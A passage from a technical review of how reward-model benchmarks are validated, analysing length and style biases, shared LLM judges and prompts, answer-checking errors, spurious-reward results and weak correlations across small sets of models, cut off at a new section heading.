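Later work found a smaller role for length. Hu and colleagues tested Tülu 2, a family of open models from Ai2, before and after DPO training, which made the answers about 40% longer. On AlpacaEval, DPO raised the win rate by 4.7 points for the smallest model and 8.3 for the largest. Against baseline answers of similar length, the gains were 3.2 and 7.0 points, or about two thirds and five sixths of the original gains. Similarly, the best policy in the PPE experiment kept about five sixths of its lead under style control.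 Both results come from DPO, however, and length may have a larger effect with PPO.

Reward models favour longer answers. Hu and colleagues scored GPT-4's concise, ordinary and detailed answers with ten commonly used reward models, and all ten gave the concise answers the lowest average score and the detailed answers the highest. Human raters also preferred the detailed answers, so the reward models were right about the direction.

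### The chain of validation

Benchmarks scored by LLM judges have no direct evidence of quality behind them, and their developers justify them by their correlation with Arena. Dubois and colleagues call Arena a "silver standard", acknowledge that its voters may focus on surface features, and chose their length correction for AlpacaEval partly because it agreed with Arena best. Arena-Hard's developers recommend it on Hugging Face's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page to anyone curious about how a model might perform on Arena. A reward benchmark validated against AlpacaEval therefore depends on AlpacaEval's agreement with Arena, and on Arena's agreement with the target quality.

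Correlations weaken along such a chain. If the first measure correlates with the second at $r_{12}$ and the second with the third at $r_{23}$, the correlation between the first and the third can be as low as

$$r_{12}r_{23}-\sqrt{(1-r_{12}^2)(1-r_{23}^2)}$$

Suppose that, across the same set of policies, a reward benchmark correlates 0.80 with AlpacaEval and AlpacaEval correlates 0.98 with Arena. The benchmark's correlation with Arena is then at least 0.66. If Arena correlates 0.70 with target quality, the same formula shows that the benchmark's correlation with target quality could be anywhere from −0.07 to nearly 1. A higher correlation between AlpacaEval and Arena would hardly narrow this range, because most of the uncertainty comes from the other two correlations.

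The best-known figure in the chain is the 98.6% agreement between Arena-Hard and Arena. Li and colleagues calculated it over all pairs among the 20 models. A pair counts 1 if both rankings confidently put the same model ahead, −1 if they confidently put different models ahead, and 0 if either ranking has no confident winner. They applied Arena's style control to both the judge's verdicts and the votes. The table compares Arena-Hard with Arena's ranking on hard English prompts, with and without style control on each side.

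| Arena votes | Arena-Hard verdicts | Agreement | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 98.6% | 96.7% |
| Style-controlled | Plain | 94.4% | 94.9% |
| Style-controlled | Style-controlled | 98.6% | 98.6% |

The judge's and the voters' rankings agree equally well when both control for style and when neither does, and agreement drops only when just one of them does. The differences are small, but this pattern would be expected if the judge and the voters have similar tastes in length and formatting. High agreement without style control is therefore weak evidence that either ranking reflects substance. Agreement with style control is better evidence, because the regression has removed the effects of length and Markdown, though not tone.

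Li and colleagues used 20 models from many developers, with Arena-Hard win rates ranging from 8.6% for Vicuna-33B to above 60%. Almost any sensible measure would put most of these models in the right order. The policies in a validation study are usually much closer in quality, so the 98.6% is weak evidence of whether an LLM judge and Arena voters would rank them the same way.

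## Judges, prompts and model families shared by benchmark and outcome

The PPE validation used Arena votes for both the labels and the outcome. Other benchmarks have shared an LLM judge, a set of questions, a family of models or a definition of good style with the outcomes used to validate them. Any of these overlaps can raise a validation correlation without a matching gain in target quality.

### GPT-4 Turbo in RMB

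Zhou and colleagues built RMB from more than 3,000 prompts, mostly from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and had 14 language models answer them. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo listed up to five features that a good answer should have, then scored every answer from 1 to 5 by how many of them it had. Two answers to the same prompt became a pair if their scores differed by less than 2.5 points, and the one that GPT-4 Turbo scored higher counts as the "better" answer.

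Three students compared a random sample of 200 pairs, and their choices matched the labels 75.4% of the time for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness. The 75.4% is respectable, since the students agreed with one another on only 70% of the helpfulness comparisons. But their check was not independent of the judge, because they saw GPT-4 Turbo's features for each prompt, along with five more from Claude 3 Opus, and picked the five they thought most important before choosing an answer. A quality missing from both models' features would probably be missing from the students' judgments too.

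A reward model that always agreed with the students would score about 75% on RMB's helpfulness pairs. Twelve of the 19 models that Zhou and colleagues tested score higher, up to 83.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the students were always right, a model could score above 75% only by sharing some of GPT-4 Turbo's mistakes. But the students are sometimes wrong, and the 75% estimate, which comes from 200 pairs, has a margin of error of at least six points, so this is only weak evidence of shared errors.

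Zhou and colleagues also tried a second judge. They compared both judges with the students' choices in a separate sample, keeping only the pairs on which all three students agreed.

| Method | Match on helpfulness | Match on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, features first | 84.7% | 97.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, single step | 76.0% | 85.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus, features first | 85.4% | 87.1% |

They conclude that the two judges give consistent results. On helpfulness, the judges are equally accurate, but the table does not show whether they are wrong on the same pairs. If their errors never coincided, they would disagree on 30% of the pairs. On harmlessness, their accuracy differs by more than ten points, so changing the judge would reverse at least a tenth of the labels.

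To validate RMB, Zhou and colleagues used reward models for best-of-5 sampling and evaluated the selected answers in three ways. One was Arena-Hard, whose standard judge is GPT-4 Turbo, and they mention no other judge. If they used it, versions of GPT-4 both labeled the better answers in RMB and graded the selected answers on Arena-Hard. A reward model that exactly copied that judge's verdicts would then get a perfect score on RMB and select the answers that Arena-Hard grades highest, including any the judge overrates.

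The other two outcome measures depend less on a judge's preferences. MixEval combines 18 existing tests with known answers, and Zhou and colleagues used its harder questions, which require written answers. AdvBench is a set of harmful requests that a safe policy should refuse. Zhou and colleagues report positive correlations with RMB across the outcome measures, and poor ones for RewardBench. The MixEval result is the most informative because a shared bias toward the style GPT-4 Turbo prefers could hardly produce it. The best test of the shared judge's effect would be whether RMB's lead over RewardBench is larger on Arena-Hard than on MixEval, but their discussion does not make this comparison.

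One further experiment could have revealed errors specific to GPT-4 Turbo. Zhou and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2-72B vote ten times each on every pair, and gave more weight to pairs with consistent votes. The correlations with the outcome measures did not improve, but they could hardly have changed, because the weighting left the eight conventional reward models in the same order on the best-of-n questions, apart from one swap between neighbours. The weights also measured only how consistent the votes were, so a pair on which both models consistently disagreed with GPT-4 Turbo would still have received a high weight.

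### Training on GPT-4's preferences

Zhou and colleagues left generative reward models out of the validation, partly because so much AI feedback could lead to "bias accumulation". The same concern applies to conventional reward models, many of which were trained on preferences from GPT-4. Starling-RM-34B, which has the highest overall RMB score among conventional reward models, was trained on Nectar, a dataset of answers ranked by GPT-4. Eurus-RM-7B, which has the highest helpfulness score among them, was trained partly on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 also scored.

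A reward model trained on GPT-4's judgments may learn the mistaken ones along with the correct ones. It would then score higher on a benchmark labelled by GPT-4 than an equally accurate reward model trained on human judgments, and win rates judged by GPT-4 would tend to confirm that ranking.

RMB's results do not show an effect this simple. Starling-RM-34B ranks only tenth of 19 on the helpfulness pairs and owes its overall position to harmlessness. GPT-4o has the best overall score, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet beats it on helpfulness. GPT-4's labels may also be good training data, in which case the reward models that learned from them deserve their rankings. Results from judges with different preferences, or from checkable tasks, could help decide between these explanations.

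Liu and colleagues considered a related problem in RM-Bench, for which GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers. They argue that GPT-4o's style gives no reward model an advantage because none of those they tested is based on GPT-4o. A stronger defence is that GPT-4o wrote both answers in most pairs, so a preference for its style favours neither. But this protects only the benchmark and not its validation, in which one of the four reward models was trained on Nectar and part of the evaluation used Arena-Hard.

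### The same questions in both tests

Lambert and colleagues took some of RewardBench's chat pairs from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, which researchers also use as outcome measures. Validating RewardBench on AlpacaEval therefore partly tests each reward model twice on the same questions. Only the questions overlap, because the policy writes new answers. But a reward model may be good at those particular questions, or its training data may have contained them, and either would raise both the benchmark score and the outcome score. Malik and colleagues collected new prompts for RewardBench 2 for this reason. In a comparison of benchmarks, *PRMB* lists RewardBench 2 as having unseen prompts and RewardBench and RMB as lacking them.

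RM-Bench reuses questions in all four of its parts.

| Part of RM-Bench | Pairs | Where the prompts came from | Outcome measures from the same source | Outcome measures from other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
| Code | 228 | HumanEvalPack | HumanEval, HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
| Maths | 529 | MATH | MATH | GSM8K, Big Bench Hard |
| Safety | 441 | XSTest and two other sets | XSTest | ToxiGen |

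HumanEvalPack contains the 164 programming problems from HumanEval, each in six languages, which gives the 984 prompts that Liu and colleagues started from. HumanEval+ has the same problems with more thorough unit tests.

For maths and code, the overlap between benchmark and outcome does not involve anyone's taste, because a program can mark the answers, but it still limits what their agreement shows. Liu and colleagues used their reward models for best-of-n sampling on HumanEval and MATH, and found that higher scores on RM-Bench went with larger gains in accuracy. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can pick the correct one of two answers to such problems, and best-of-n tests whether it can pick a correct one from a larger set. Good results on both confirm that the skill carries over from pairs to larger sets, but not that it carries over to unfamiliar problems, for which MBPP+ and GSM8K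 are better evidence.

### Length and Markdown as a shared definition of style

RM-Bench has three versions of every answer. GPT-4o wrote a long original with Markdown, then removed the formatting for the second version and summarised the text for the third. Liu and colleagues took the two features, length and Markdown, from Arena's style control. Their *hard accuracy* is the share of comparisons a reward model gets right when the wrong answer has the more appealing style. In the chat part, concise correct answers average 40 tokens and detailed wrong ones average 406. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best average accuracy of the nearly 40 reward models they tested, scored 89.0% when the right answer had the more appealing style and 46.6% when the wrong one did.

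For the validation, Liu and colleagues used four policies from Ai2's Tulu 2.5 series. Each policy was trained using PPO with a different reward model, and each reward model was trained on a different dataset (HH-RLHF, StackExchange, Arena votes from 2023 or Nectar), cut to 60,000 examples. They first compared the reward models' hard accuracy in chat with the policies' *style-control score*, which measures performance on Arena-Hard after controlling for length and Markdown. Policies trained with reward models that had higher hard accuracy scored better.

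This shows that a reward model's resistance to long wrong answers carries over to the policy. But the benchmark and the outcome measure define style by the same two features, and the style-control score leaves out how good the policy is. Suppose one policy wins 30% of comparisons with and without style control, while another wins 40% without it and 36% with it. The first has the better style-control score, but the second wins more often with or without style control. Liu and colleagues' check with AlpacaEval has the same limitation, because they measured how much a policy's win rate rose when the scoring controlled for length.

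Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may be biased towards phrases such as "think step by step", and they found that one Tulu reward model strongly preferred bare code to code with an explanation. RM-Bench does not vary these features and Arena's style control does not adjust for them, so a reward model could rely on them without any penalty in either score.

The second comparison is better evidence about quality because it covers maths, code and safety, where length and formatting affect the scoring less. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07) for RM-Bench and 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench. Each figure seems to be based on twelve data points. Even if those were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be −0.04 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and −0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench, which are too wide to establish that RM-Bench is the better predictor.

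Liu and colleagues also had some freedom in choosing what to correlate. RM-Bench has easy, normal and hard accuracies, and they used the hard accuracy for maths and safety but the normal accuracy for code. Their reason is plausible: code answers tend to look alike, so style matters less. But choosing one of three accuracies for each of three kinds of task allows 27 combinations, and the reported correlation is for one of them.

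### Reward models and policies from one family

Reward models can also favour the answers of particular language models. In part of the RMB validation, Zhou and colleagues took each of the five candidate answers from a different model. They chose small models of similar ability over larger ones because they had noticed that the reward model "tends to favor a specific model". Malik and colleagues found that reward models favour answers from the model they are built on.

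RMB's pairs come from 14 models, so a reward model can gain or lose points by favouring one of them. This bias has little effect in ordinary best-of-n sampling, where all the candidates come from one policy. The difference should usually weaken the correlation between benchmark scores and downstream outcomes, but the bias could strengthen it if the favoured model wrote many of the benchmark's better answers and the outcome judge favours the same kind of writing.

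A family connection between reward model and policy can change how well training itself works. This seems to have happened when Malik and colleagues paired Llama-based reward models with a Tulu policy. The RM-Bench validation had no such mismatches because all its reward models and policies belonged to the Tulu family. Liu and colleagues concede that the correlation may not hold for other base models, training algorithms or settings.

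*Probing Preference Representations* describes MRMBench, a benchmark that has even more in common with the outcome used to validate it. Its developers freeze the reward model and train a small classifier on the list of numbers the model computes for an answer just before the score, not on the score itself. The classifier predicts labels for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

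For the validation, the developers trained their ten reward models on random samples of a preference collection called Unified-Feedback. The starting policy was a Llama model, like the reward models, and was trained on 100,000 preferred answers from the same collection. After PPO, they measured a separate win rate against the starting policy for each of the six properties, using XSTest prompts for harmlessness and AlpacaEval prompts for the other five. The validation correlation for each property was above 0.8.

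The verbosity result shows the difficulty most clearly, because it compares a classifier that predicts whether an answer is succinct or verbose with a win rate specific to verbosity. A high correlation means that reward models that represent length well lead to policies that do well on length, which may have little to do with whether the answers are good. Because the ten reward models differed mainly in how much data they were trained on, the helpfulness score might also predict the harmlessness win rate about as well as it predicts the helpfulness win rate.

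### A shared rubric

*Personalized RewardBench*, which tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants, has the most complete overlap between benchmark and outcome. Its 2,830 questions come from an existing dataset that lists what the user needed from the answer to each question. A language model used this list as a rubric, writing the chosen answer to meet it and the rejected answer to avoid meeting it. The paper gives this model as Gemini 3 Flash in its main text and as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in an appendix.

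Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct also judged the outcome. The researchers used six reward models for best-of-16 sampling and PPO with a very small policy, had each resulting policy answer the benchmark's questions, and asked the judge whether the answers met the same rubrics.

There is a good argument for using the same rubric in the benchmark and the outcome measure, because a rubric that correctly describes what the user wants defines the quality both should measure. The researchers criticise earlier studies for relying on generic judge prompts that ignore what makes an answer good for a given question. Sharing a correct definition of quality does no harm, unlike sharing a judge's mistakes. But if the rubric leaves out something the user cared about, neither the benchmark nor the outcome measure will detect the omission.

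Despite so much overlap, the validation correlations are low, at 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. The table lists each reward model's benchmark accuracy and the average rubric score of the answers, both averaged over the three subject areas. The starting policy scored 0.136.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
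| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The reward model that did worst on the benchmark produced the second-best answers with both methods. Without it, the correlations across the other five would be 0.70 and 0.90, so the result depends largely on one model. With six reward models, a benchmark that ranked them at random would reach a correlation of 0.26 about one time in three and 0.37 about one time in four. The researchers describe their rankings as statistically robust because the confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy are narrow. Those intervals come from about a thousand pairs per subject area and do not measure the uncertainty of a correlation across six models.

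The evidence for the judge is also weaker than it looks. It agreed with human raters on 97.5% of the benchmark pairs, but each pair contains one answer written to meet the rubric and one written to miss it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge scored the bad answers much higher than the human raters did, with an average of 0.39 against 0.12, and scored the good answers lower, with an average of 0.86 against 0.97. The best-of-16 test was far harder, because the judge had to separate sets of answers with averages between 0.179 and 0.226.

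The researchers tested whether style reveals which answer was chosen. A classifier that used only the frequencies of common function words, such as "the" and "of", identified the chosen answer with 61% to 65% accuracy, depending on the subject. The researchers conclude that style alone does not reliably separate the answers. But four of the six reward models in the table score only two to five points above this classifier's average of 64%, and InternLM2 1.8B scores well below it. The classifier was trained on the benchmark's own labels, so the comparison is not quite fair to the reward models. More reassuringly, no reward model's accuracy changed by more than about two points when a language model paraphrased all the answers.

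### A shared reference answer

In PRMB, the counselling benchmark, the chosen answer in each pair is the counsellor's original reply, taken from real cases, textbooks or a synthetic dataset. Ten language models wrote the rejected answers, with instructions to include some subtle harm, such as judging the client or failing to listen. The outcome measure, BERTScore, also uses a counsellor's reply as its reference text. A reward model that has learned to recognise counsellors' wording can therefore do well on both the benchmark and the outcome, and a policy that gives equally good advice in different words gets a lower BERTScore.

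As precautions, the developers removed answers much longer or shorter than the reference replies and used prompts held out from the benchmark for validation. Three licensed practitioners also compared 200 of the pairs and preferred the original counsellor's reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of them. Their choices support the labels but do not validate BERTScore, which has to rank answers that all come from a language model and may all be acceptable.

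PRMB's validation correlation was 0.70 (p ≈ 0.036), against 0.63 (p ≈ 0.067) for RewardBench 2. These p-values are consistent with nine reward models, in which case the difference between the correlations is equivalent to swapping two models that are two places apart in both the benchmark's ranking and the BERTScore ranking. RewardBench 2 is a general benchmark whose pairs do not use the counsellors' replies as the right answers. Its similar correlation suggests that most of PRMB's agreement with BERTScore comes from general differences between the reward models, and that the shared reference reply adds little.

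## Task suites with checkable answers

When a program grades the policy's answers, the outcome measure cannot share a benchmark's bias toward length or an LLM judge's mistakes. Many validation studies therefore use a suite of checkable tasks, as Malik and colleagues did for RewardBench 2. But the programs also grade some answers incorrectly, and a policy's score on a suite can rise substantially even when the policy was trained on a random reward.

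### How a program marks an answer

Suites commonly include GSM8K, MATH, IFEval and HumanEval+. GSM8K contains school-level word problems with numerical answers. MATH contains competition problems, whose answers can also be fractions or algebraic expressions. For both, a program finds the final answer in the policy's text, usually inside a box (a LaTeX command that frames the answer) or after a phrase such as "the answer is". It then tidies the answer, for example by removing spaces, and compares it with the key. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers* that a program that compares text may treat equal answers, such as "1/2" and "0.5", as different.

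Each HumanEval+ problem describes a Python function for the policy to write. A test program runs the code on a list of inputs and counts it as correct only if every output matches the expected one. IFEval gives the policy instructions, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas, and a short script can verify whether the response follows them.

None of these programs scores the explanation, so padding answers does not raise a policy's GSM8K score, and bold text does not help a function pass its tests. In the PPE experiment, the length-only baseline did worse than chance on the checkable pairs. IFEval is a partial exception, because a policy that writes more may meet a minimum length by accident.

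The programs also give full marks to a correct number reached by faulty reasoning and to a useless answer that obeys an IFEval instruction. When Malik and colleagues built the instruction-following part of their benchmark, they removed the strictest rules, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, because following them made the answers noticeably worse.

### Errors in extraction, keys and tests

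Programs that mark maths answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed 58 studies of marking errors, cite one in which a rule-based program wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500, a 500-question subset of MATH, and accepted no wrong ones. In the same study, a language model acting as the marker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. If $f^+$ is the share of wrong answers that a marker accepts, $f^-$ the share of correct answers that it rejects and $a$ the policy's true accuracy, then

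$$\text{measured accuracy} = f^+ + (1-f^+-f^-)\,a$$

Suppose two policies answer correctly 50% and 60% of the time. The rule-based program would score them at 44.8% and 53.8%, a gap of nine points. The language model would score them at 58.7% and 63.7%, a gap of five. Both graders rank the policies correctly as long as each grader's error rates are the same for both policies.

A checker's error rate can differ between policies that write their answers differently. Four configurations of widely used maths checkers were given the same correct answers, rewritten in mathematically equivalent forms, and accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. For one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Changing the extraction method can move a MATH score by up to ten points, which is more than the difference between most policies in a validation study. Malik and colleagues left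 DROP, a reading-comprehension test, out of their PPO results because of problems with answer extraction.

Answer keys are sometimes wrong. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, the original version of HumanEval+. They also describe a study that collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong, for use as bad training labels, and found that 16.4% of them were right, because either the key was incomplete or the grading program had failed to recognise an equivalent answer.

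Unit tests tend to err in the other direction, accepting bad code. When researchers gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests, measured pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%. Stricter tests can also reject correct code. The original tests for MBPP, another set of Python problems, accepted 15.3% of one set of programs that an extended version rejected, but on inspection only about half of those programs were wrong.

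These errors do less harm in a validation study than when developers use the programs' verdicts as the training reward. Training on the verdicts pushes the policy towards answers that the programs wrongly accept. In a validation study, the reward comes from the reward model and the programs mark the answers only afterwards, so training pushes the policy towards such answers only if the reward model happens to favour them.

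Formatting can create such an overlap. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) tested four 7-billion-parameter base models, and a version of each trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems, on multiple-choice questions from other subjects. When the answers were scored with extraction programs copied from public code, the trained models were 22.5 points more accurate on average. Lyu then rescored the same answers with a single program that could read an answer either in a box or in the text, and the gain shrank to 4.0 points, so 82% of the reported improvement came from the format. The untrained models often wrote "The correct answer is B", while the trained ones put the B in a box, where most of the extraction programs searched first.

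The share was 77% when language models read the answers instead. In a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with another method, formatting explained almost none of the gain. It also explained very little on GSM8K and MATH-500, where both versions boxed at least 96% of their readable answers.

A reward model that mildly prefers boxed answers could appear to make a policy more accurate. Researchers can easily check for this by grading the stored answers again with a second extraction program.

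### Random rewards that raise maths scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open maths model from Alibaba, with randomly assigned rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers. An earlier version of the paper also reported gains of 24.1 points from rewarding wrong answers and 13.8 from rewarding answers in the right format. The same methods often did not improve Llama 3 or OLMo 2, two other families of open models.

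Shao and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt, raises the probability of those with above-average rewards and lowers the probability of the others. Random rewards are as likely to raise an answer's probability as to lower it, so they should not improve the model on their own. Shao and colleagues attribute its progress to clipping, a rule that stops GRPO from raising a word's probability by more than a set amount, such as 20%, in one update. A word with a probability of 0.5 reaches that limit at 0.6, but one at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02, which is impossible. Clipping therefore never limits increases for words that are already very likely, and over many random updates the model's existing tendencies grow stronger. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, tended to work through problems in Python-like code without running it. The share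 of answers that did this rose from 65% to over 90%, and these answers tended to be more accurate.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that the model's training data included questions from the test. When they gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It also answered 53.6% of these incomplete questions correctly. On LiveMathBench, a more recent test, it completed none of the questions word for word.

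They then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in any training data. Correct rewards improved the model steadily on these problems, while random rewards produced unstable training and no reliable gain. The comparison is not perfectly matched, because the correct rewards gave partial credit for answers close to the right number.

Part of the improvement on MATH-500 may also come from measuring the starting model's accuracy too low. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen models did much worse when questions were in the official chat format, and that the apparent gains mostly brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to its accuracy without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven papers on reinforcement learning and found that several had understated the starting model's accuracy, in some cases by so much that the trained model did worse than the properly measured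 untrained one. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the original paper's team, reports that an odd prompt improved the same Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training.

Others doubt that contamination is the whole explanation. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that clipping affected no more than 0.2% of words when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and that random rewards often worked better without it. Random rewards without clipping also raised a Llama model's MATH-500 accuracy from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before training broke down. That model had learned from the answers of a stronger reasoning model. Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models benefit because most of the answers that random rewards reinforce are already correct. But they acknowledge that both the original Llama model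 and the model it learned from show signs of contamination on MATH-500, so the Llama result does not rule out memorised answers.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, offer better evidence that contamination is not the whole explanation, because they tested their models on newly generated problems. They compared two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one from the end of its general training and one from early in the next stage, which added more task-focused data. Both trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the later checkpoint had written the answers, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7.

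In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random characters. A still later checkpoint started at 20.5% accuracy and reached up to 68.5% when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem, but never exceeded 23% without it. They conclude that random rewards can bring out abilities that the model already has but does not use reliably.

The researchers disagree about what the model had before training, but none of them thinks the random rewards taught it which answers were correct. A large gain on a maths suite is therefore weak evidence that a reward model's scores were informative. In their ICML summary of the work, Shao and colleagues recommend including spurious rewards as a control in future experiments.

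Validation studies are partly protected because they compare reward models with one another, and a gain that every policy would have made anyway does not change their ranking. But that gain leaves less room for the models to differ. If random rewards provide 21.4 of 29.1 points, only 7.7 points separate a useless reward from a perfect one.

Results also vary randomly between training runs. In 16 training runs of Mao and colleagues' later checkpoint on the earlier one's answers, the average gain was 4.5 points, but one run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. A study that trains only one policy per reward model could attribute a lucky run to a good reward model.

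### Best-of-16 with 113 reward models

Malik and colleagues avoided training noise in their first validation experiment by using best-of-16 sampling. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open model from Ai2, wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and each of 113 reward models picked one from the same 16. Across the reward models, the average RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with the average result on seven tasks. Six of the tasks have checkable answers: GSM8K, MATH, IFEval, HumanEval+, the trivia set PopQA and the reasoning set Big-Bench Hard. The seventh, AlpacaEval 2, is scored by an LLM judge, so the judge's preferences affect the average.

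If the 113 reward models were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would be about 0.82 to 0.91. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the models were variants the researchers trained from a few base models and datasets. Shared prompts cannot explain the correlation, because RewardBench 2 uses new prompts.

Results by subject also support the benchmark. Its maths section predicted scores on GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval+ especially well. Its sections on staying on topic and on treating equally good answers alike correlated less with the tasks because, according to Malik and colleagues, no task tests those skills. None of the seven tasks measures safety either, although safety questions make up about a quarter of the benchmark.

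The researchers had also tried generating the answers with stronger models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but these got too many of the questions right. A reward model's choice affects the score only when some of the 16 answers to a question are right and some are wrong. Suppose a strong model gets all 16 right on 85 of 100 questions, all wrong on ten and a mixture on five. The best and worst possible reward models would then differ by only five points, compared with 50 if a weaker model gave mixed answers on 50 questions.

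Choosing a weaker model is sound experimental design, because a model that answers nearly every question correctly leaves little room for reward models to make a difference. But the 0.87 describes choices between a weak model's answers. With a stronger policy, the choice of reward model should matter less on these tasks, and the benchmark should predict less of the difference.

### Seventeen PPO runs

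In the second experiment, Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. They measured each policy by its average score on nine tasks. The starting model averaged 54.1, and a version trained by DPO on the same kind of preference data averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, similar training prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
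| Built on Tulu, trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, different training prompts | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on Llama 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

Malik and colleagues included the three reward models with flipped labels as a control. One scored close to chance on all five reward benchmarks they tried, so its rewards must have been almost uninformative. The policy trained with it averaged 54.2, practically the same as the starting model. The gains from random rewards that Shao and colleagues saw in Qwen therefore do not seem to have occurred here. This fits what Shao and colleagues also found, that Llama models, on which Tulu 3 8B is based, often do not benefit. The worst reward model lowered the policy's average to 38.0, so the rewards clearly mattered.

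Whether RewardBench 2 predicts PPO results depends on which of the 17 reward models are included. The table gives Pearson correlations calculated from the published scores.

| Reward models included | Number | Correlation with best-of-16 | Correlation with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Without the worst one | 16 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| Without the three with flipped labels | 14 | 0.65 | −0.72 |
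| Tulu-based with similar prompts | 9 | 0.71 | −0.26 |

The Pearson correlation of 0.72 across all 17 reward models depends largely on one model, which has a benchmark score of 6.1 and a policy average of 38.0. Such an extreme case has a large influence because Pearson's coefficient gives more weight to points farther from the averages. Spearman's coefficient for the same 17 models is −0.04.

Without the three bad reward models, the correlation turns strongly negative because five of the remaining 14 did not match the policy. Three of these are the Llama-based reward models that also spoiled PPE's correlation. The other two, trained on different prompts, scored well too but produced worse policies than the nine that matched. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model.

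Among the nine reward models that matched the policy, the correlation of −0.26 is practically meaningless because its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.79 to 0.49. The policies' averages are only 1.2 points apart. If nine equally good policies each got about half their answers right on a separate set of 500 questions, chance alone would usually spread their averages over about two points. This study used the same questions for every policy, which reduces that noise but does not remove it. One reward model with a benchmark score of 49.8 produced a slightly better policy than one with a score of 68.5 (60.2 against 59.8).

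Malik and colleagues tried several training settings and reported the best intermediate version of each policy, which may have hidden some differences. This fairly represents what a careful developer would get, but if a policy had improved and then collapsed, as in Lai and colleagues' experiment, the reported result would have reflected only its peak.

Another benchmark would hardly have changed these results, because scores on RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, RewardBench and the two parts of PPE correlate with one another at 0.89 to 0.98 across the 17 reward models. The three bad reward models inflate these correlations too. Without them, the correlation of RewardBench 2 with RM-Bench falls from 0.96 to 0.78, and with PPE's human-preference set from 0.89 to 0.46, so the benchmarks are much less consistent in ranking the decent models than in picking out the terrible ones.

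### Screening out bad reward models

Malik and colleagues describe a good benchmark score as necessary but not sufficient for successful training, so they do not regard the PPO results as a failure of the benchmark. Among their reward models that matched the policy, all nine that scored 49.8 or more produced policies that averaged at least 59.5, while the three that scored 41.4 or less produced policies that averaged at most 56.4. A developer who had used the benchmark only to reject the worst of these matching models would have ended up with a good policy every time.

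That is useful, but the test was easy because few developers would consider a reward model trained on flipped labels. More realistic failures, such as a reward model trained with too little data or a poor learning rate, would better test where the cut-off lies.

If all decent reward models lead to equally good policies, a developer has little reason to care which one ranks first on the leaderboard. Malik and colleagues note that earlier research also found similar PPO results for reward models with different accuracies. But a suite of mostly checkable tasks can show only that the policies are equally good at those tasks. The nine policies might still differ in tone, in honesty about what they don't know, or in how well they help with a vague request.

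Neither benchmark scores nor best-of-16 sampling would have revealed the mismatch between reward model and policy. Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest RewardBench 2 score, 72.6, also picked the best answers in best-of-16 sampling, but the policy trained with it averaged only 54.5, barely above the starting model. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers who plan to use PPO to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model family instead of downloading the reward model itself.

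## Tests that separate quality from shared confounds

Votes, LLM judges and checkable tasks can all be wrong about quality, but researchers can still test whether a benchmark and an outcome agree because of a particular shared flaw, such as a bias toward long answers. Most of these tests use data that a validation study already has.

### Partial correlation

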